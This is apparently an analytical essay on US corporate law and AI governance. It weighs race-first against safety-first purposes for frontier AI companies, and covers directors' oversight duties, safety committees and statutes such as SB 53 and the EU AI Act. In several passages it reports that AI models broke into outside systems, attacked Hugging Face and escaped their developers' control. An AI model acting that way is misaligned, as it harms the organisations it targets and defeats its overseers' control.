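In September, after several companies' models had broken into outside systems, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026), and Trump called it only "morally binding". But its signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, agreed that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (Webindia123, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*, 2026). A developer that harms somebody will therefore find it hard to argue that Washington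 told it to put speed first.

### May a company adopt such a purpose?

An ordinary corporation may pursue any lawful business, and most businesses try to beat their competitors. A race-first purpose would matter only when winning cost stockholders money, for example if a developer gave up ten years of profit to stay ahead of China. Directors who did this out of patriotism would face the same objection as craigslist's owners, who preferred public service to profit. Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors*, a chapter of teaching materials, describes disloyal directors as often "motivated to act for reasons other than the best interests of the corporation".

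A public benefit corporation (PBC) would be a safer choice. The Delaware Code lists economic and technological effects among its examples of a public benefit, so national leadership in AI could qualify if it made Americans safer or richer. Practical Law (2020), a reference service for lawyers, notes that the statute does not specify how narrow the benefit must be.

The company's own victory is harder to fit into that definition. "To build AGI before anyone else" describes a gain for stockholders unless the certificate names other beneficiaries. A careful lawyer would write something like "to secure American leadership in AI for the benefit of the American people".

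Even with that wording, winning would not automatically come first, because a PBC's directors must balance the stated benefit against stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company affects. Founders could try to add a ranking, citing OpenAI's rule that directors consider only the mission on safety questions. But OpenAI's mission covers everyone its models might harm. A rule requiring directors to disregard those people for the sake of a national lead would conflict much more directly with the duty to balance, and a court might refuse to apply it.

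A charity could perhaps pursue national leadership too. US tax law treats advancing science and lessening the burdens of government as charitable purposes, and Treasury regulations accept some research that helps an area attract or keep an industry. The charity would have to serve the public rather than one company, and research that is an ordinary part of commercial operations would not qualify. The OpenAI Foundation could not simply switch to such a purpose, because its existing assets are tied to a mission that covers all of humanity, and about 96% of people live outside the United States.

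### Would it protect directors who cut testing?

Suppose a PBC's board shortens a model's safety tests from eight weeks to two to launch before a rival. If a stockholder complained that the directors had balanced the company's interests badly, they could cite a race-first purpose in their defense as a reason for the rush. But the balancing rules already give a PBC's directors strong protection against such complaints, whatever the company's purpose.

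Even at an ordinary company, stockholders can't sue directors merely for harm to their other investments. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Meta stockholder argued that directors should consider the harm a company does to the rest of the economy, because most investors own shares in many companies. The Delaware judge rejected this and held that directors owe duties to stockholders "as investors in that corporation". A pension fund, for example, could not sue an ordinary AI developer's directors merely because a reckless launch had damaged the fund's other holdings.

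The purpose would not excuse directors who approved the shorter tests without asking what those tests might miss, because their decision would still be uninformed.

### Can directors break the law to win?

A company's certificate can adopt only lawful purposes, so an instruction to win "at any cost" would not authorise directors to break the law. The judge Leo Strine wrote in a 2011 case about the coal company Massey Energy that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers", as quoted in Allen Matkins' *What Vice Chancellor Strine Got Wrong In Massey Energy Co*. Directors who adopt a policy of breaking the law are disloyal even if the company profits, according to Open Casebook's *In re Fox Corporation Derivative Litigation*. Open Casebook's *Illegality* (2024) explains that they may have to pay damages themselves and that the certificate cannot excuse them.

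This rule matters for AI because the fines are small. If launching a month early would bring in an extra $200 million, a developer that committed one violation of its safety framework to do so, and paid California's maximum fine of $1 million, would still be $199 million ahead. Uebler (2008), in *Shareholder Police Power*, starts by assuming that breaking the law is sometimes rational for a company that cares only about profit. Delaware's rule forbids directors to break the law even when the profit would exceed the fine. If they did, a stockholder could sue them on the company's behalf for the losses that followed.

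It is difficult to prove that directors knew they were breaking the law. In the Massey case, which followed a 2010 mine explosion that killed 29 people, the law firm Morris James reports that the court found a viable claim against the directors, but that stockholders would have had to prove the directors knew they were doing wrong to win damages. The court saw a large difference between pushing the limits of safety regulations and knowingly endangering the mine. By that reasoning, an AI developer's directors would probably not be liable for reading an unclear statute in the company's favor. Their risk of liability would be much greater if they approved a release after their lawyers told them it would violate the company's framework.

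Uebler proposed that courts make such cases easier by presuming bad faith when directors knowingly break the law. The rule may vary between jurisdictions. Allen Matkins quotes the law professor William Moon, who calls the Cayman Islands and Nevada, where xAI was first incorporated, "corporate lawbreaking havens".

### The duty to watch the main risk

Directors can also be liable for what they fail to find out. In *Caremark* (1996), which involved a health care company's illegal kickbacks to doctors, the Delaware Court of Chancery said that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for keeping themselves informed about legal compliance. Delaware's Supreme Court later made this part of the duty of loyalty. Directors breach it if they make no real effort to create such a system, or if they consciously ignore its warnings. Stockholders rarely win these cases, because an honest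 attempt is usually enough to avoid liability, even if it fails.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that the duty still has force. Blue Bell Creameries sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Its board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for hearing about it, and managers had not passed on alarming test results. The company argued that it had followed food safety regulations and that inspectors had visited its factories. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

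The 2021 ruling on Boeing is closer to an AI race. Boeing had developed the 737 MAX in a hurry to compete with a new Airbus model, and two crashes killed 346 people. Stockholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not ask managers for regular safety reports, and treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The court let the claims against the directors go ahead, and the parties settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. Catching up with Airbus was a lawful aim, but it did not excuse the board from asking whether the aircraft was safe.

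The same reasoning should apply to an AI developer, because courts look at which risks are central to the business, whatever its stated purpose. A company that sells AI models to millions of people could not avoid the duty by stating in its certificate that its only purpose is to win.

It is harder to say whether *Caremark* covers the risk from a dangerous model. Delaware courts have mostly applied it to breaches of law and have been reluctant to extend it to ordinary business risks. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a suit against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company that hackers had used to reach its customers, partly because the company had not broken any law. A developer's directors could make the same argument about a safety test that no law required.

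State safety statutes weaken that argument. California now requires the largest developers to follow their published frameworks, so one that ignores its framework breaks the law as well as putting its business at risk. The statutes' effect on directors' duties may therefore matter more than their small fines.

Stockholders can also compare a board's conduct with the White House accord. Its signatories promised to have an independent committee of directors oversee safety controls, receive auditors' reports and make sure the problems they find get fixed. A signatory's board that had no such committee would struggle to explain why the company had called these measures critical. Setting one up would do much to meet the first part of the duty, but the board would still have to act on what the committee learned.

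On the day the companies signed, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' computers (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A stockholder would ask what the directors did about those warnings or, if the warnings stopped with the executives, why the board had no way of hearing about them. Stockholders can demand some board records before they sue, and in the Blue Bell and Boeing cases the absence of safety discussions from those records helped the stockholders.

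### Claims by people who are harmed

Someone injured by an AI model can sue the developer for negligence regardless of what its directors owed to stockholders. The court would ask whether the company took reasonable care, and the company could not defend itself by saying it was trying to win a race.

A race-first purpose could also expose the company to punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate. California allows them if the injured person proves by clear and convincing evidence that the defendant acted with "conscious disregard" for others' safety. If the defendant is a corporation, someone senior must have taken part in that conduct or approved it. A sentence in the certificate that ranked winning above safety would have come from the company's most senior people.

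In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages after a Ford Pinto caught fire in a collision, killing the driver and badly burning a 13-year-old passenger. The trial judge cut this to $3.5 million, and an appeals court upheld the reduced award. Ford had developed the Pinto on a rushed schedule. The strongest evidence was that managers went ahead with the design even though they knew that crash tests on prototypes had shown the fuel tank was vulnerable to rear impacts, and that a fix would cost only a few dollars per car. A general slogan about winning would add much less, and a judge could exclude it if it seemed more likely to inflame the jury than to inform it. But a lawyer who had evidence of a failed safety test could use the company's purpose to explain why managers had ignored it. Florida's suit against OpenAI already draws a similar link between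 racing and harm.

The purpose could also help an antitrust plaintiff. To prove illegal attempted monopolisation, the plaintiff must show that the company intended to monopolise a market, and a stated aim of dominating AI would be some evidence of that. Courts know that competitors often boast about crushing one another, so the plaintiff would still have to show that the company had used unfair methods and was likely to gain a monopoly.

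Safety statutes apply whatever a developer's purpose is, and none of the rules described here has an exception for companies trying to beat China. Besides the state laws on safety frameworks, the European Union's AI Act requires safety testing and incident reporting for the most powerful models (CGTN, 2026). EY (2026) describes a bipartisan draft bill from two US House members that would require outside audits of frontier developers and protect whistleblowers.

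### Two companies with different purposes

Suppose two PBCs, Harbor and Summit, are identical except for one line in their certificates. Harbor's public benefit is "the safe development of advanced AI", and Summit's is "American leadership in advanced AI". Both are listed in New York. Each has a new model that fails a safety test because it can help criminals attack hospital computers. A fix would take two months, and a Chinese company is about to launch a similar model.

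Releasing now would earn each company an extra $300 million. If there is a 1% chance of an attack that does $10 billion of damage, the expected harm is $100 million. Both boards could reasonably decide to release on these figures, although Harbor's would need to explain how releasing fits its purpose.

If the chance of an attack is 10%, the expected harm rises to $1 billion. At Harbor, the public benefit and the interests of affected people now both favour delay, and only stockholders' money favours release. At Summit, the public benefit and stockholders' money can both favour release. Summit's directors could also say that a national lead is worth far more than $1 billion, and nobody could prove them wrong, because such a lead has no market price.

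| What the board might do | Harbor (safe development) | Summit (American leadership) |
|---|---|---|
| Delay for two months | Allowed | Allowed, since an accident could cost the country its lead and harm the public |
| Release with a 1% chance of an attack | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| Release with a 10% chance of an attack | Open to challenge, but not certain to be unlawful | Easier to defend |
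| Release without asking for the test results | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Knowingly violate a safety framework that state law requires it to follow | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Tell customers that the model passed | Not allowed | Not allowed |

The wording matters most for the release with a 10% chance of an attack, but Harbor's directors might win even there. They could argue that the Chinese model will be more dangerous and that hospitals need a well-supported American product to defend themselves. A stockholder would have to show that no sensible person could believe this.

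The same people could sue both companies. Stockholders with large enough stakes could claim that the board had balanced competing interests badly. Claims about lawbreaking or failed oversight concern other duties, so the minimum stake probably wouldn't apply to them. A state attorney general could enforce the safety statutes, and a hospital could sue for its losses.

The wording would affect what these plaintiffs could use as evidence. Harbor's customers might argue that its stated purpose led them to trust its safety claims, which would strengthen a deception case. Summit would have misled fewer people about its priorities, but an injured hospital could cite those priorities when seeking punitive damages. Summit's purpose might also influence its staff long before a case reached court. An engineer at Harbor who wanted to stop the release could quote the certificate to her manager, but a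 manager at Summit could quote its certificate as a reason to go ahead.

### The best case for putting winning first

The argument for putting winning first is that somebody will lead in AI and will have enormous power over everyone else. The White House's Action Plan argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. If the leader would otherwise be a hostile government that uses AI for surveillance and conquest, or a company that ignores safety altogether, losing could be more dangerous than releasing a flawed model.

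A purpose of national leadership could also restrain a company in ways that the pursuit of profit would not. Its directors could refuse to sell their best models to a hostile state, or spend heavily to stop spies from stealing them, even if stockholders lost money. Investors and recruits would also know what they were joining, which critics think a promise to benefit humanity doesn't make clear.

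The first difficulty is that a country can win without a particular company winning. If the danger is that China will lead, a victory by Google or Anthropic would remove it as well as one by Summit. Summit's purpose might then require it to help the strongest American developer instead of competing with it, much as OpenAI promised to do in its assist clause. A company that races against its American rivals in the name of national security is mostly pursuing its own interests.

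Being ahead also weakens the case for haste. When Trump rejected the May order, he said the United States was leading China and "leading everybody". A country with a lead can use some of it for safety. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's mathematical model of the race, the lead that left a 60% risk of disaster leaves an 80% risk if each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A purpose that puts winning first pushes a company towards that attitude.

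The Space Race, which both Lehane and the White House cite, supports caution better than they suggest. In January 1967 a fire during a ground test killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. NASA stopped crewed flights for about 20 months while it redesigned the spacecraft, and still landed people on the Moon in July 1969, ahead of the Soviet Union. But that race had a clear finish, and AI developers have no agreed point at which one of them has won and can slow down, so a company that put winning first could postpone safety indefinitely.

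Directors who believe that a hostile state must not lead in AI can act on that belief without a race-first purpose. Harbor's certificate would let them release a model quickly if they thought a rival's victory would make AI more dangerous. Summit's wording gives them extra freedom only when they want to win even though they think winning would make AI less safe.

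## What could make a purpose bind more firmly?

Harbor's directors could probably get away with releasing a model that had a 10% chance of enabling an attack on hospitals, even though their certificate commits them to safe AI. Reformers have proposed several ways to give such a purpose more force. Weiss argues that any special structure for an AI company must improve the company's decisions without driving away so much money and talent that the public loses more than it gains. He concludes that the structures tried so far do this only in unusual conditions.

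He argues that such terms have drawbacks, because investors who cannot influence when a company is sold will pay less for its shares. Founders may work less hard if outsiders can dismiss them over a debatable safety judgement, and engineers may prefer an employer that doesn't cap their gains. Famous founders can impose such terms anyway, but most start-ups can't. Anthropic's listing supports his point about famous founders, since investors bought its shares despite a blunt warning that it might sacrifice their returns. OpenAI's history supports his point that founders' bargaining power weakens as their company needs more capital.

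Weiss also counts slower innovation as a harm to society, whatever the risks of the technology. That is reasonable for a start-up that makes scheduling software. But many critics think speed itself is the danger in frontier AI, so a structure that slowed a leading developer might be working as intended. Reforms that apply only to the largest developers avoid much of his objection, because those companies can afford them.

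### A purpose that ranks safety first

Founders could use the certificate to rank safety above the other interests that a PBC's directors have to balance. OpenAI's mission-only rule partly does this, but it restricts the reasons directors may act on, which are hard to prove. A stronger clause would forbid an outcome. For example, if a model failed a test chosen by the company's safety committee, the company could not release it until the committee agreed that the fault was fixed. A judge could tell whether directors had broken such a clause without guessing at their motives.

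Marquis wants the law to make PBCs write specific, measurable and time-bound goals into their governing documents, and tie staff bonuses and promotions to those goals. This would deal with vagueness, but a company that writes its own targets can choose easy ones. Tests for dangerous abilities also go out of date quickly, and a certificate is slow to amend. It would be better to put the rule in the certificate and let the safety committee update the tests.

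The rule also has to apply at the right moment. Andrew Muchin Goldblatt argues, in an abstract published by LexBlog, that OpenAI's new structure creates real friction but "fires on the wrong triggers". In his view, Delaware designed the PBC for businesses that wanted to add a public purpose, whereas OpenAI already had a mission and used the form to legitimise profit. The California memorandum may contain a badly placed trigger, since it requires OpenAI to give 21 days' notice before it changes its mission but not before it tests a model that can hack other companies.

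A strict rule will sometimes lead to the wrong decision. If a rival is about to launch something more dangerous, a delay could leave the public worse off. The certificate could let directors override the committee by a unanimous vote if they publish their reasons. Some boards would abuse this exception, but outsiders could examine the reasons they gave.

### Making the purpose harder to delete

Shareholders can remove a Delaware public benefit corporation's purpose by majority vote unless its certificate of incorporation requires a larger share of the votes. In *Shared Code*, the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on democratic control of technology, recommends that AI companies use their structure and "external entities" to lock in their values.

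The simplest way to make a purpose harder to change is to raise the voting threshold. If Anthropic's certificate required 80% of the general vote to change its purpose, the founders' 50.1% would no longer be enough, and they would also need about 60% of the votes cast by Class A holders. But xAI easily met a two-thirds requirement, and investors who want more profit may be glad to vote to remove a purpose. Requiring the consent of someone with no shares is safer, as long as that person cares about the purpose.

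Locks also preserve mistakes. If OpenAI's founders had made their early promise to open-source its technology permanent, they would have locked in a mistake. A long public notice period would be a less drastic safeguard. If a developer had to announce any change to its purpose six months in advance, staff, customers and regulators could react before it took effect. None of these measures would stop a company from keeping its stated purpose on paper while ignoring it in practice.

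### Boards that do not overlap

Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of the public benefit corporation (PBC) they are supposed to oversee. Four of them would have to leave the PBC's board for a majority of the Foundation's directors to be separate from it. The Foundation could then replace the PBC's directors without most of its members having to vote for their own removal.

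Separate directors know less about the business. Weiss distinguishes conflict problems, in which directors see a danger but put something else first, from competence problems, in which they fail to see it. Outsiders reduce conflict problems but may worsen competence problems, especially compared with founders who understand the technology. He thinks outsiders do best where the technology is mature, where supervision calls for policy judgement more than technical skill, or where the outsiders are exceptionally able. The technology in frontier AI is rarely mature. OpenAI could reduce the problem by giving every separate director the same right Zico Kolter has to attend the PBC's meetings and see its papers.

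Having separate boards also does not reduce the pressure that founders, investors and suppliers can put on directors. OpenAI would therefore gain more from separate boards if it also had several suppliers and enough cash to survive a long delay.

### A safety body with its own staff

Fan and Nguyen want to change state corporate law instead of relying on unusual corporate structures. Under their proposal, every AI start-up would need a board committee on AI safety, made up of three independent directors who are experts in the field. The committee would recommend a compliance framework to the board, require periodic audits and hold managers accountable for the results. They suggest that the National Venture Capital Association, the trade body for start-up investors, could publish a list of researchers willing to serve, to help companies find members.

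They model the proposed committee on the audit, pay and nominations committees that public companies already have. They admit that a new committee would cost start-ups money they need for building models, but consider AI safety important enough to justify it. The reform would apply even to companies that never adopted a special purpose. But it would also narrow the purpose of safety, because they describe the committee as making safety a priority "for the benefit of the shareholders", and a danger that fell entirely on other people might get less attention.

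Fan and Nguyen do not propose giving their committee a veto or a budget. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) already has more power than theirs would have, and it did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face. A safety committee may also need money for its own advisers, as audit committees have. Since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, US rules have required listed companies to pay for the advisers their audit committees choose to hire. A safety committee with the same right could employ people to read test logs and question engineers. Fifty such people at $1 million each would cost $50 million a year, which Anthropic earned about every ten hours in the first nine months of 2026.

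Marquis would give similar power to one person, a chief ethics officer with direct access to the board and authority to halt or reshape a product. An officer works full time and can act faster than a committee, but managers can more easily isolate or dismiss one employee.

A body meant to halt decisions needs more than a right to hear about them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic 75% for having a body outside the board that oversees decisions. Part of the evidence was a rule that executives who decided to release a model would "share their decision" with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. That rule gives the trustees advance notice but no power to block the release.

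### Who else should be able to sue?

Only stockholders with large enough stakes can sue a Delaware PBC's directors for balancing its interests badly. Weiss notes that there are no reported suits to enforce a PBC's mission in Delaware. Marquis calls the stockholders' remedy hollow because AI's harms mostly fall on other people, over a long time. Delaware could let its attorney general sue too, or recognise certain nonprofits as representatives of the public.

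The new plaintiffs would still lose most cases if directors only had to show that a sensible person could agree with them. A wider right to sue therefore needs a clearer duty, such as the ban on releasing a model that has failed a test. A rival could also fund a case to slow a competitor, and an elected attorney general could use the mission to punish a company for its politics. Legislators could limit both risks by allowing court orders but not damages, and by requiring a judge's permission before a case begins.

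Founders can already bind a company by contract, without new legislation. Section 122(18) of Delaware's corporate law lets a company sign a contract with a stockholder that requires "the approval or consent of 1 or more persons or bodies" before it takes specified actions. A safety nonprofit could buy one share and receive a contractual veto over releasing certain models. If the company ignored the veto, the nonprofit could sue for breach of contract without having to argue about how the directors balanced competing interests. Weiss uses this provision to argue that ordinary corporations can protect safety about as well as PBCs. He warns that courts have not yet settled its limits, and that other stockholders might claim the directors breached their duties by signing such a contract.

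In the announcement of her study, Lévesque points advocates to shareholder activism and to the stricter accountability that securities law imposes on listed companies. Neither requires a new statute, and even a losing shareholder vote can embarrass a board. But Anthropic's founders can outvote any proposal, and securities law punishes a company for misleading investors but not for abandoning the public. These tools are therefore better for exposing a company that breaks its stated purpose than for making it keep to that purpose.

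### Reports that somebody checks

Marquis would replace Delaware's biennial statements to stockholders with detailed annual reports to the public on safety, bias, environmental effects and the use of data. Independent experts would audit both the figures and the way the company is run.

California alleges that OpenAI did not disclose every loss of control over its agents. An auditor with access to the company's logs could have checked this. Judging whether a model is safe is much harder, because AI has nothing like the accounting standards that financial auditors use. An auditor who depends on the company for fees may be reluctant to fail it, so the safety committee or a regulator should choose the auditor.

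Publishing more has drawbacks. Rivals could use detailed results to judge how close they are to catching up, and plaintiffs can use frank admissions in court. Companies could give auditors the full data and publish a shorter version, so that at least someone outside the company could check whether the summary was fair.

### Would the guardians answer to anyone?

Many of these reforms protect the people in charge of the mission from investors, and that protection worries Fried and Reiter. According to Governance Intelligence, they see the most danger when the mission is broad, contentious or hard to measure. Fortune (2026) counts only three companies that have ever let the people in charge of the mission override investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Three cases are too few to establish a failure rate or a long record of success.

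Hard-to-amend purposes make this problem worse, because even a large majority cannot correct a bad mission. A safety body with a veto also makes it worse if its members choose their own successors. Separate boards can reduce or worsen the problem, because they hold the company's managers to account but their own directors may answer to no one. Audits and wider rights to sue reduce the problem by letting outsiders find out what the guardians did and challenge it. A clause that forbids specific outcomes also helps, because people can judge directors more easily against a definite rule than against the good of humanity.

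*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) describes a more radical option, a golden share that can outvote all a company's other shares and is held by a trust that exists to serve a purpose. A committee would run the trust, and its members would be either a representative sample of the public drawn by lot or people elected by the company's stakeholders. This committee would have a better claim to speak for humanity than trustees who appoint one another. But ordinary citizens would struggle to judge a model's test results, and a national sample would still leave out most of the world. Citizens might be better at choosing and removing expert trustees than at deciding on releases.

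### Should the duties come from statute instead?

Some critics think trying to improve corporate purposes is a mistake. De Brún and Satija, in *Big Tech's Big Lie*, call technology companies' claims to serve the public "a mirage of altruism" that helps them avoid regulation, and want governments to regulate AI now. Caio Machado, a research fellow at Harvard, similarly argues in CIVICUS Lens' *AI GOVERNANCE* (2026) that without legal requirements, safeguards depend largely on each company's policies.

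The best argument for statutes is that they cover every developer. A purpose binds only the companies that choose one, and those companies may lose business to rivals that didn't. California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act impose the same duties on Anthropic as on Meta, which has no special purpose.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
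| Main safety duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Test models, and assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Minimum level of safety | Whatever the developer's framework sets | No fixed number, but the developer must address the risks |
| Outside checks | The developer must disclose how far it used outside evaluators | The European Commission can evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so |
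| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Report without undue delay |
| Withdrawing a model | No such power | The Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it for refusing |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

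The European law is stronger than California's. Three per cent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion, a thousand times California's maximum penalty for one violation. The European law also requires developers to reduce serious risks, while a developer can comply with California's law by following a weak framework it wrote itself.

Statutes answer part of the objection about accountability, because voters can replace the legislators who write them. They are also harder to escape than corporate law. US courts generally apply the law of the state where a company is incorporated to its internal affairs, so Fan and Nguyen's committee would depend mainly on Delaware law, and a developer that disliked the rule could reincorporate in Nevada. The developer could escape the European Act only by keeping its models off the European market.

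But legislators have to describe a danger before they can regulate it. Both laws use computing power to decide which models to cover, so a developer that finds a way to build a dangerous model with less computing power may fall below the threshold. Under SB 53 as California passed it in 2025, a loss of control counts as a reportable incident in its own right only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI could argue that the Hugging Face attack did not qualify. A safety committee with a broad purpose and its own staff could have investigated the first escaped agent without waiting for a death or injury.
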